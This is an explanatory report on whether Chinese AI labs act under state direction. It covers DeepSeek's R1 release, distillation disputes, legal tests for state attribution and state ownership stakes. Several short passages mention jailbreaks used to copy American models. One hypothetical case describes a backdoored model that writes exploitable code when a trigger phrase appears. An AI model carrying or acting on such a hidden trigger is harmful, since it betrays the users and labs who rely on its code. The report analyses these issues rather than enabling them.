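# Chinese state direction of AI development: coordinated competition or sabotage against Western labs?

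## What is the claim, and who are the companies and state bodies involved?

China's leading AI models come mostly from private companies that the government partly funds, licenses and sometimes instructs. American politicians and investors have argued since January 2025 over whether these companies compete for themselves or on the government's behalf. Their main rivals are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (the "Western labs"). "The government" here means the Party-state, which is the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and the government bodies it leads, treated as one system.

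### January 2025

DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. TechNode (2025) gave its price as $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.21 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The investor Gavin Baker said R1 cost 93% less to use than o1, OpenAI's comparable model (quoted in McKenna, 2025, *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*). Anyone could also download R1 and run it without paying DeepSeek.

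American technology shares fell sharply on Monday 27 January. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* reported that the Nasdaq index fell 3.1% and Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, fell just under 17%. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in value, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, fell only 2.1%, and Alphabet, Google's parent, fell 4.2%. Investors marked down chip sellers much more than model sellers, presumably because a cheap model led them to expect that the industry would need fewer chips.

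Three days earlier, on 24 January, Neal Khosla had already written on X that DeepSeek was "a ccp state psyop + economic warfare to make american ai unprofitable". Khosla runs the health-care start-up Curai and is the son of the OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla. *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) reproduced the post in full. Khosla argued that DeepSeek was faking a low cost to justify a low price, and that it set the low price so that customers would switch and American companies would suffer. He gave no evidence for either claim.

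Much of the comment in the following days was about the first step. Press reports said DeepSeek built R1 for under $6 million, but that figure covered only the final training run of V3, the earlier model on which DeepSeek built R1. Baker pointed out that DeepSeek's own technical paper excluded the cost of prior research and experiments. The figure was badly misleading as the cost of R1, but DeepSeek had published the exclusion itself, which is hard to reconcile with a charge of faking. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, raised a more serious doubt. He told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which American export controls barred it from buying. If he was right, DeepSeek had both a much larger budget than people supposed and a reason to hide it. Elon Musk replied "Obviously", but McKenna records no proof from Wang.

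Others thought the low cost was plausible on engineering grounds. Aravind Srinivas, founder of the AI search company Perplexity, explained that DeepSeek had stored numbers in eight bits instead of the usual sixteen, which halved the computing needed without losing accuracy. Meta's chief executive reportedly set teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it. The technology magazine Futurism disputed the second step of Khosla's argument. It argued that American AI was unprofitable regardless of what China did, and that if anyone was waging economic warfare, it was Washington, whose chip controls may have pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency.

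None of these replies shows who, if anyone, directed DeepSeek. A company can understate its costs for ordinary commercial reasons, and it can have state backing even if its accounts are honest.

### Three different accusations

The argument has since spread well beyond one social-media post. People mean at least three different things by a Chinese state operation, and each claim needs different evidence.

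The mildest version of the claim is that the Party-state steers a national industry by setting goals, supplying money and favouring some technologies over others. Hardly anyone denies this, but people disagree about how much of China's rise in AI it explains. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, describes the prevailing view in Washington as being that Chinese firms have followed a 2017 plan for world leadership in AI by 2030. Lin thinks that market forces have driven China's rise as much as state direction has, and that Beijing often struggles to impose any order on the competition. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) similarly concludes that private firms produced most of the growth and that state support made them more competitive.

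A stronger claim is that the state coordinates the labs against their Western rivals. Scott Galloway, an American marketing professor, makes this claim in a passage that Marcus quotes at length in *Could China devastate the US without firing a shot?* Galloway argues that the American economy has become a giant bet on AI, so China can hurt it by flooding the market with cheap models that are nearly as good. He expects the Chinese sector to do so "under the direction and encouragement of the CCP". He opens with the advice he would give Xi Jinping, so the passage provides a motive and a workable method, but it contains no order, meeting or document to show that anyone in Beijing has adopted the plan.

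Political language tends to treat Chinese AI companies and the Party as one actor, which is what a claim of coordination has to establish. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the CCP, spoke of "CCP models such as DeepSeek", according to The Diplomat (2025). OpenAI wrote in Fox Business' *DeepSeek is the newest front in the AI competition* that the United States was competing with the Party itself.

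The most serious accusation is sabotage, meaning that the actor intends to damage the Western labs and conceals it. The clearest example is a GovCIO Media opinion piece, *The DeepSeek Saga Analyzed as a Cognitive Weapon*, which presents the January events as steps in an attack: release the model free, tie the story to Nvidia's shares, and let American commentators spread alarm. Yet one of the steps begins "Regardless of intent", and consequences listed in order look like a plan whether or not anyone planned them. A rumour that somebody around DeepSeek bet on a fall in Nvidia's shares by short-selling also belongs with the evidence on sabotage. Neal Khosla's post fits both the second and third claims, since he alleged a state campaign conducted through an open price and false accounts.

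Some of the accusers have money at stake. Vinod Khosla, who was speaking of a "techno-economic war" with China by March 2026 (Fortune, 2026), invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called him "quite paranoid about China" and said the investment was one reason Khosla distrusted freely downloadable models. Khosla denied that it influenced him, as reported in the Free Press Journal's *'My Investment In OpenAI Has No Impact On My Opinions'*. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta was giving away its own models at the time. Both men should therefore be asked for evidence, though having an interest doesn't make either of them wrong.

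### The companies

Nine companies matter most. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese corporate records, identifies five start-ups as the independent developers of leading models and classes the large technology groups as incumbents. The start-ups depend on their models to survive, while the large groups have other businesses besides AI.

| Company | Kind | Base and background | Main AI products |
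|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Start-up | Hangzhou, 2023; grew out of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer | V and R models |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up | Beijing, 2023; led by founder Yang Zhilin | Kimi |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai | Start-up | Beijing, 2019; came out of Tsinghua University; listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | GLM |
| MiniMax | Start-up | Shanghai, 2021; led by co-founder Yan Junjie; listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | MiniMax models |
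| StepFun | Start-up | Shanghai, 2023; led by Jiang Daxin, formerly of Microsoft | Step models |
| Alibaba | Platform | Hangzhou; online retail and cloud computing | Qwen |
| ByteDance | Platform | Beijing; owner of Douyin and developer of TikTok | Doubao |
| Tencent | Platform | Shenzhen; WeChat, games and cloud computing | Hunyuan |
| Huawei | Platform | Shenzhen; telecoms equipment and phones | Pangu models; Ascend AI chips |

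Huawei trains models, but it matters more as the maker of China's best-known partial substitute for Nvidia's chips. Other Chinese developers therefore depend on it in a way they do not depend on Tencent or ByteDance.

The two groups in the table are linked by investment. By WireScreen's count, Tencent has invested in all five start-ups and Alibaba in three. Both companies also continue to build models that compete with those of the start-ups. Shared shareholders could in principle pass a common plan between firms, but rich incumbents would also be expected to invest in start-ups as a hedge against being overtaken, so the investments alone do not favour coordination over rivalry. WireScreen also found that none of the five began as a state-owned company and that public money came later, in widely varying amounts.

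### The state bodies

"Beijing" is shorthand for a number of offices with different jobs, and for the Party leadership above them. According to RAND, Xi used a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025 to call for self-reliance and for hardware and software that China controls itself. Putting such a line into practice falls to bodies further down:

- The State Council is China's cabinet, and it issued the 2017 AI plan.
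- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the planning ministry. It drafts the five-year plans and reviews large investment projects.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates manufacturing, telecoms and software.
- The Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet and its content, and companies have to register public chatbots with it.
- The Ministry of Commerce handles foreign trade and investment, including China's own export controls.
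- The national AI fund, in full the National AI Industry Investment Fund, invests in AI companies. RAND puts its size at $8.2 billion.
- The "Big Fund", in full the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, does the same for chip makers and their suppliers.
- Local governments run investment funds, laboratories and industrial parks, and hand out vouchers for subsidised computing.

Lin counts more than thirty provincial governments that back their own chosen AI firms, often in competition with neighboring provinces, and notes that Anhui's development plan cites regional competition as the reason for its AI spending. A Chinese lab with government funding may therefore be serving the goals of a city or province rather than a national policy against the United States.

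### Open weights and distillation

Two technical terms recur in the accusations. The first, "open-weight," describes how a company releases a model. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model gives good answers. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it for no more than the cost of the computing. People often call these models "open source," but the term is loose because most developers don't publish their training data. American users include Airbnb, whose customer-service chatbot runs on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Fortune.

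Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model or monitor how people use it, and any user with some skill can remove the safeguards. The developer also earns no fees from people who run copies on other machines. This lost income makes open weights look suspicious to people like Galloway, who infer that a company giving away its product must want something other than money. Whether that inference holds depends on what else a company gains from a free release.

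Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model gains much of the stronger model's skill at a fraction of the original cost. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about unauthorised distillation, in which a developer uses somebody else's closed model against the owner's terms. In January 2025, Baker said that DeepSeek probably could not have trained R1 without access to OpenAI's models, and American accusations have become far more specific in 2026.

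### How far behind are the Chinese models?

The scheme Galloway describes depends on Chinese models being close enough to American ones for customers to switch. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months.

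A newer estimate, from Epoch AI in May 2026, compares open-weight and closed models from any country. It found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. That gap is eight points on Epoch's index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The strongest open-weight models in the data were Chinese, so the figure is a fair guide to the Chinese lag. It does not show that the lag shrank from seven months to four, because the two estimates cover different models and periods.

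Any estimate of the lag also depends on which models are compared. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models at intervals and two models seldom have the same score, so a model has to be compared with the nearest rival above it, the nearest below it, or a smooth line drawn through all of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. The lag is therefore eight months if measured from GPT-5 and five if measured from Gemini 3 Pro. The scores also have margins of error several points wide.

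In July 2026 UK AISI, a British government body, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute tested the models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks, one of which requires 32 steps to break into and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

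In the same tests, one full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 at advertised prices with either Anthropic model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Galloway's description of a somewhat worse but far cheaper rival is accurate for DeepSeek, at least in this domain.

The narrowing may not last. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, and UK AISI declined to predict that open models would make similar jumps. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. CAISI (2026), the American counterpart of UK AISI, tested the model jointly with UK AISI and placed it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. However, The Decoder notes that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and set a new record for open-weight models.

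## What would count as state direction, competition or sabotage?

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about the copying of American AI models. News reports disagreed about whom he had accused. PC Gamer quoted him blaming "foreign entities, principally based in China". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described the culprits as "China-backed actors". The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) accused the country itself in its headline. These descriptions differ because a company can be based in China without the government's backing, or have that backing without taking orders.

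The memo also included the phrase "coordinated campaigns", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. Kratsios was referring to tens of thousands of proxy accounts and to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. One company can coordinate thousands of accounts without working with another company.

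Proving state-directed sabotage means showing both that Beijing directed the act and that its purpose was hostile. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a government can order a firm to compete honestly, and a private firm can sabotage a rival on its own initiative.

### Degrees of state involvement

Cyber-security analysts faced the question of what counts as state direction long before AI labs did. In *Beyond Attribution*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, Healey (2012) complained that analysts had become fixated on tracing the machines behind an attack. He thought policymakers needed to know "who is to blame?" more than "who did it?", and he proposed a "spectrum of state responsibility" with ten grades. Public evidence about AI labs is seldom good enough to tell ten grades apart, so this report uses a five-step scale.

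| Healey's grade | What the government does | Step used here |
|---|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack | Aware, at most |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates but cannot stop it | Aware |
| State-ignored | Knows about it and chooses not to act | Tolerates |
| State-encouraged | Encourages it as a matter of policy | Encourages |
| State-shaped | Gives the attackers some support | Encourages |
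| State-coordinated | Suggests operational details to the attackers | Coordinates |
| State-ordered | Directs outsiders to attack on its behalf | Orders or carries out |
| State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of its own forces, which attack | Orders or carries out |
| State-executed | Attacks with forces under its control | Orders or carries out |
| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and outsiders together | Orders or carries out |

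The state can be involved to different degrees when a lab copies an American model. It is aware of the copying if officials only know about it, and tolerates it if they could stop it but have decided not to. It encourages the copying if a ministry recommends or pays for it, and coordinates it if a ministry gives several labs parts in a joint effort. The state is most involved when an official tells a lab to copy a particular model or a government institute does the copying itself.

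State direction here means that a government body tells a firm to do a specific thing or controls the firm's decision. A firm that joins a ministry's plan because the plan suits it, and is free to leave, is coordinating with the state. If the firm has no real power to refuse, the ministry is directing it, even if the ministry asks politely.

Healey was writing about attacks, which governments ought to stop. Selling a cheap model is not an attack, and every government tolerates lawful discounts. A government on the lower steps is therefore to blame only if the conduct itself is wrong, and an accuser has to establish that separately.

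The scale also helps in interpreting official statements. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is the lowest step on the scale, and the agencies called even that only likely. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also noted the gap between awareness and direction.

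A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, reported state involvement two steps higher. It found that Beijing was encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. But manufacturers can distil models they own or have the developer's permission to distil, so encouraging the technique is different from encouraging firms to break an American company's terms. The government's involvement could therefore be at one step for distillation in general and at another for unauthorised distillation.

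Firms coordinate when several of them act on a shared plan, with or without government involvement. Similar behaviour is weak evidence of such a plan. Petrol stations can all cut their prices on the day the oil price falls without one, and labs that face the same chip shortage and the same customers may also make similar choices. Better evidence would be messages between the labs, a division of the work, or a sacrifice that made sense for one lab only if the others had promised to make it too.

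### The legal test

International law sets a stricter test for state direction, because a state is not normally responsible for what private people do. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), private conduct counts as the state's own only if the person or group was in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out that conduct. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts, and its articles are not a treaty, though courts use them widely.

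Courts have disagreed about how much control is enough. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), which concerned American support for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did with it. To attribute a particular abuse to the United States, Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operation in which the abuse took place. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that general dependence and support were not enough.

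The same judgment contains an even more demanding standard, which Álvarez Ortega (2015) calls the strict control or agency test. It applies when a group depends on a state so completely that it is in effect one of the state's organs. All the group's official acts then count as the state's, so there is no need to examine each operation.

In the *Tadić* case of 1999, appeal judges at the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found effective control too demanding and required "overall control" instead. A state had to do more than finance and equip an armed force. It had to help plan and supervise the force's operations, but it did not have to order each one. The Commission points out that this tribunal tried individuals, and that the judges were deciding which laws of war applied, not whether a state was liable. In the Bosnian genocide case, which Azarov discusses, the International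 Court later found the *Tadić* test insufficient for establishing state responsibility. Effective control is therefore the safer standard for a claim against China, with overall control as a more lenient alternative.

No court has applied either test to an AI lab, but what each would require is fairly clear. For effective control, an accuser would need evidence about a particular campaign, for example that officials chose which American model to copy, supplied the accounts, or decided when the copying should stop. For overall control, it could be enough that officials regularly helped to set the lab's research plan and supervised the work, even if nobody could trace a given campaign to them. A specific instruction would be enough by itself. Grants and subsidised computing would satisfy neither test, since the *Tadić* judges expressly required more than money and equipment.

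State ownership would not prove state direction either. According to *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, written for the Berne Union, an association of export-credit and investment insurers, even full ownership and general control do not make a company's commercial act the state's. The state must have directed or controlled the specific operation, and the act must have been an integral part of it.

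Chinese practice often gives officials a good deal of influence without meeting these tests. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, describe state-appointed directors and "golden shares", which are stakes of about 1% that can carry a veto over major decisions. In their account, firms know what officials expect and follow the state's priorities without needing formal instructions. On the five-step scale, such a firm has received encouragement but not direction. A veto gives officials the means to go further, but they control a decision only if they use the veto or threaten to.

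Even specialists can use the word "control" inconsistently. Cheng and Lim say in a footnote that state-backed shareholders control the voice-technology company iFlytek and the insurer Ping An, but in the main text they treat the state as a non-controlling shareholder in both. Any count of "state-controlled" AI companies depends on the definition of control used.

A sceptic could object that these definitions are too lenient towards Beijing. *Honing Cyber Attribution* warns that governments may delegate work to private agents to hide their own part in it. If firms can guess what the Party wants, officials may not need to give orders at all. The scale should therefore keep its middle steps, since the absence of a published order is not proof of independence. But this does not justify presuming direction. If obedience proved direction and disobedience proved that the direction was well hidden,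 no evidence could count in a firm's favour.

Under Article 2, a legal case requires both that the conduct be attributable to the state and that it breach one of the state's international obligations. A discount on a chatbot does not obviously breach any.

### What the act is for

Rival companies and governments can hurt one another in ways that differ a great deal in purpose. Four kinds of conduct matter here:

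- Ordinary competition is an attempt to win customers with a better or cheaper product. Rivals lose those customers, and sometimes go out of business.
- Industrial strategy is a government's use of money, rules or its own purchases to build up an industry at home.
- Appropriation is taking what belongs to a rival without permission.
- Sabotage is a covert act whose purpose is to damage a rival's ability to work.

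The categories overlap in practice, since a government can pay for a price war as part of an industrial strategy.

Appropriation is the hardest of them to apply, because people dispute what "belongs" to a lab. The American agencies stress that Chinese companies violated the terms under which the labs sell access. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce responded that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Party-run Global Times). That is a fair point about the technique, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the terms. Appropriation here includes taking a model's answers in a way its owner has forbidden, whether or not a court would call it theft.

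Sabotage depends on purpose, and harm alone is poor evidence of purpose. SOC ACE (2025), a British research programme on organised crime and corruption, tried to define the "state threats" that worry security services in a July 2025 briefing. The briefing gives the example of a government that misses its climate targets, which harms other countries but is not a hostile act (reprinted in Republic of Agora, 2025). It also found that existing definitions differ over how much hostile intent a threat requires. Its own definition covers acts that a state initiates or only encourages, if someone carries them out for that state's purposes. That threshold is well below the legal one, so two analysts could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether China is "behind" an act.

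One way to tell whether an actor intends to harm a rival or only foresees the harm is to ask whether it would still act if the rival were unharmed. A dentist knows that drilling will hurt but would gladly use a painless drill, while a torturer would not, because he intends the pain. DeepSeek could easily have foreseen that a very cheap model would cost OpenAI some revenue. That shows nothing about its purpose, because any company with a good, cheap product could have foreseen the same.

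The test needs care when two firms compete for the same customers. A sale that DeepSeek gains may be one that OpenAI loses, so it makes little sense to imagine the gain without the loss. It is better to keep the lost sale but imagine that it does no damage, because OpenAI could replace every departing customer the next day. A discount meant to win customers would still have worked, while one meant to make OpenAI run out of money would have failed.

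Harm can also be a means to profit. In predatory pricing, a firm sells at a loss to drive out a rival, then raises its prices. The firm intends the harm, because the discount would be pointless if the rival survived. However, the act is not covert, because the rival can see the price. The definition of sabotage requires both a hostile purpose and concealment of the act itself or whatever makes it harmful, so an open act with a secret motive does not qualify.

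Acts with mixed motives are harder to classify. An official may finance a lab to create jobs in Hangzhou and also welcome the harm it does to companies in San Francisco. If he would have financed it anyway, the harm is a side effect, however he feels about it. But he might have paid less, or paid later, if no American company had been likely to suffer. We should therefore ask whether the prospect of harm affected the size and timing of an act, as well as the decision to go ahead.

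Nobody can rerun history with an unharmed rival. The test defines what a claim of sabotage must mean, and judging from a company's behaviour whether the claim is true is a separate problem.

### Five hypothetical cases

Suppose a state fund buys shares in a lab, and the lab then sells its model abroad at a loss. If the lab's managers chose the price, this is competition supported by industrial strategy, and the state has at most encouraged it. If the fund invested on condition that the lab undercut American prices, the state directed the price cut. China could be legally responsible for that instruction even if the fund belonged to a city and nobody in Beijing knew about it, because Article 4 of the Commission's articles treats local authorities as organs of the state. If the support would end as soon as an American competitor closed, that would suggest its purpose was to harm the competitor.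 Even then, the price would be public, so "economic warfare" would be a more accurate term than "sabotage".

A lab that publishes a strong model for anyone to download is competing in the ordinary way if it would gain enough from the release even with OpenAI's revenue untouched. The government may have approved the release without ordering it. Scott Galloway's theory, that the Party is using cheap models to hurt the American economy, also requires an instruction or shared plan, and a release that would not have been worthwhile without the damage. Even then, the model itself would be public. Neal Khosla's accusation against DeepSeek came closer to sabotage because it involved deception. He alleged that the company had falsified its costs to make a hostile price look natural.

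Copying a rival's answers against its terms is appropriation. It is usually covert, because the rival would block the accounts if it recognised them. Secrecy alone does not make it sabotage, since the copier wants the answers and would want them just as much if the copying did the rival no harm. The copier even has a reason to want the rival to stay in business, because a bankrupt lab would produce no better models to copy. According to NDTV, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said that heavy reliance on distillation could leave Chinese developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe the aim of the copying as closing the gap with American models. A state that ordered the copying would be directing appropriation, which is serious but is not sabotage.

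A ministry might also block an American company from buying a Chinese AI start-up. This needs no test of control, because the ministry is an organ of the state and its decision is the state's own act. The case therefore ranks at the very top of the scale of state involvement. The case for sabotage is still very weak, because the likely purpose is to keep engineers and technology in China. The ministry would presumably want that even if the American company found an equally good start-up elsewhere.

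The last case is a flaw that somebody hides in a published model. The model might write secure code until a request contains a certain phrase, and then write code that an intruder can exploit. If a Western lab used the model, the flaw could expose the lab's own systems. This is sabotage on both counts, because the flaw serves no purpose unless it harms someone and works only while it stays hidden. An accuser would first have to rule out an accident, since models often write insecure code that nobody planned. Even a deliberate flaw would not show who was responsible. An intelligence service or a company with a grudge could have ordered it, or a single employee could have planted it alone.

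The same definition has to apply to Americans. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise labs to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers, to make copying less worthwhile. This comes close to sabotage as defined here, because the change is hidden and works only by making the copier's model worse. Unlike the hypothetical saboteur, the labs have the defence that they are protecting their own product from customers who break the rules. But The Next Web notes that a lab will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who will then get worse answers without knowing it.

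## How much state money is in the Chinese labs, and does it bring control?

State investors own part of at least four of the five leading Chinese start-ups. The stakes are mostly small, and officials rarely hold them in their own name. The stakes matter because a shareholder can sometimes tell a company what to do, while public money without that power can only encourage it.

### How public money reaches a lab

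A government guidance fund uses public money to draw private capital into industries the state favours. Its managers seldom choose the companies themselves. In *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang draws partly on interviews with Chinese investors to describe a 100 billion yuan national venture fund launched in 2025. It finances three regional funds, which finance smaller funds that invest in start-ups and are typically run by private venture capitalists.

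Local officials and private fund managers both attach conditions to their investments. Officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave, and many require a company to bring investment back to their area. Fund managers want a set date when they can sell their shares. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a redemption clause, which requires the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as a deadline for listing on the stock market. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable.

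Such clauses give investors a lot of leverage, but the investors use it to get jobs, local spending and their money back. A lab that must go public within a few years or repay its backers is badly placed to sell at a loss for a decade in the hope of ruining OpenAI. Galloway's theory would need investors willing to wait longer for their money.

Still, private managers don't always make the investment decisions themselves. Wang notes that some government investors make the managers clear every decision with them, and that some veto companies or pick them directly.

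Other public money reaches companies more directly. The industry and finance ministries set up the national AI fund in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and the fund can buy shares in companies itself. State enterprises such as China Mobile invest too, as do cities and the National Council for Social Security Fund, which manages the country's pension reserve.

The Big Fund for the chip industry is far larger than the national AI fund. It raised 138.7 billion yuan when it began in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in its third phase in 2024. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in The Wire China that the AI fund's initial capital came from this third phase. The funds' similar names have caused some confusion about who invested in DeepSeek.

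### How much money there is

China's guidance funds had 7.7 trillion yuan, or about $1.1 trillion, in registered capital by the end of 2024. Wang explains that this total covers 2,178 funds in every industry, and that investors have promised the money but not necessarily paid it in. The total includes partnerships that build infrastructure, and without those it falls to 6.44 trillion yuan. People often mistake the 7.7 trillion for China's spending on AI. Nearly a quarter of the money that guidance funds invested between 2000 and 2023 went to companies with some connection to AI, a category much wider than the developers of leading models.

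Deal counts give a better idea of the trend. Analysts at the data company PitchBook counted fewer than ten AI deals a year with a government-linked investor before 2018, and more than 140 in 2025, according to Fortune. These counts show how often the state takes part but not how much it paid, since a city fund that adds a little money to a private round counts the same as one that pays for all of it. Kaidi Gao, one of the analysts, said the state was investing where it could most readily make a difference, naming chips, computing infrastructure and hardware.

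State investors also supply most of the money that Chinese fund managers invest. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, cites the data provider Zerone, which put the state's share of committed private-equity capital at over 90% in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. The share rose partly because foreign investors left. By Wang's figures, deals with foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture-capital deal value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. Funds that raise dollars brought in nearly 14% of new money in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025. American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI drove out some foreign investors, and Chinese labs now reportedly need clearance from Beijing to accept American capital. Chinese venture capitalists who want to raise a fund today may have few sources of money apart from the state.

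China's AI investment totals are small next to America's. PitchBook puts Chinese AI deals at $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, less than half the 2021 peak of $23.3 billion. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* estimated private AI investment in 2024 at $9.3 billion in China and $109.1 billion in the United States. All the money in China's national AI fund equals less than 8% of that American figure. The investment totals leave out what firms like Alibaba and Google spend from their own profits.

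The Chinese figure will be much higher for 2026. DeepSeek alone raised about $23 billion in two rounds, more than twice China's usual annual total.

### What the share registers show

A company's share register lists its direct owners, which are often funds or partnerships. Look-through ownership traces each of these back to its own investors and multiplies the stakes at each step. If a city owns 40% of a fund and the fund owns 10% of a lab, the city has a look-through stake of 4%.

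WireScreen traced the indirect owners of the five start-ups in August 2026, and the most striking result was for Moonshot. None of the thirteen direct shareholders in the company's Beijing business is a government body, but WireScreen found that eighteen government bodies hold a combined look-through stake of 18.1% through them. The pension reserve fund has the largest share, at 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau with 2.7% and the State Council's asset commission with 1.3%. The city of Yangzhou has 1%, and the smallest holder, a district asset office, has 0.1%.

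WireScreen sells this kind of data, so it has a commercial interest in finding state owners that a casual reader of the register would miss. That is no reason to reject its figures, but some are better supported than others. Zhipu had to disclose its owners in the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, which lists government bodies as holding 4.9% and Tsinghua University, a public institution, another 3.5%. DeepSeek's 0.28% also appears in press reports of the company's registration. Moonshot's 18.1% is WireScreen's own calculation and appears in no filing, so an outsider would have to trace the ownership again to confirm it.

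The Moonshot figure may be too high or too low as a measure of the state's role. WireScreen separately lists 4.5% held by state enterprises and 3.6% held by guidance funds, and leaves out another 1.8% held by state-linked insurers. It warns against adding these to the total. But the calculation covers only the Chinese operating company. Like many Chinese start-ups, Moonshot also has a holding company abroad, whose investors do not appear on the Chinese register. Press estimates of Alibaba's stake, for example, range from the mid-teens to 36%. The state could own 18.1% of the Beijing company but a much smaller share of the whole group.

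Chinese shareholder registers can be very misleading. The last one WireScreen obtained for StepFun lists the founder as owning 99% of the company, although Tencent had also invested. StepFun has since reorganised, and its new register was still pending in August.

| Company | Government interest | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 18.1% of the Beijing company, all of it indirect | Founder Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% of the Beijing company |
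| Zhipu | 4.9%, plus Tsinghua University's 3.5% | Eight shareholders who act together hold 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.28% in August 2026, about 5% by November | Founder Liang Wenfeng |
| StepFun | Shanghai state investors and China Life joined in January 2026; size unknown | Unclear until the new register appears |
| MiniMax | WireScreen gives no figure | Co-founder Yan Junjie, through shares with extra votes |

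Eighteen holders would also find it hard to act together. Yangzhou and Shenzhen have different interests, and a pension reserve has good reasons to own part of a fast-growing company regardless of what happens to OpenAI. When a state body invests through someone else's fund, the fund's manager normally votes. The 18.1% stake is good evidence that public money has helped Moonshot, but weak evidence that anyone in government runs it.

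### DeepSeek and the Big Fund

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. In May, FT中文网's *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China’s ‘Big Fund’ leads investment talks*, a Financial Times report, cited four people who said the Big Fund was in talks to lead the company's first funding round. Other outlets soon reported the deal with more certainty. The Next Web ran the headline *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*, though its article still mentioned talks. Fortune reported on 19 May that DeepSeek had taken its first outside investment, from the Chinese government.

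By July, however, the register listed two new DeepSeek shareholders, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), from a Chinese financial site. The national AI fund held about 0.28%, and a partnership for the other investors held about 8.52%. Tencent had the largest share of the partnership, at over 33%, followed by the battery maker CATL. The other named investors were technology companies and private investment firms. Together, the named investors account for roughly 99% of the partnership, so the Big Fund cannot have been a lead investor. The Financial Times may well have been right about the talks, but the May reports are not proof that the Big Fund financed DeepSeek, because the deal they described did not happen in that form.

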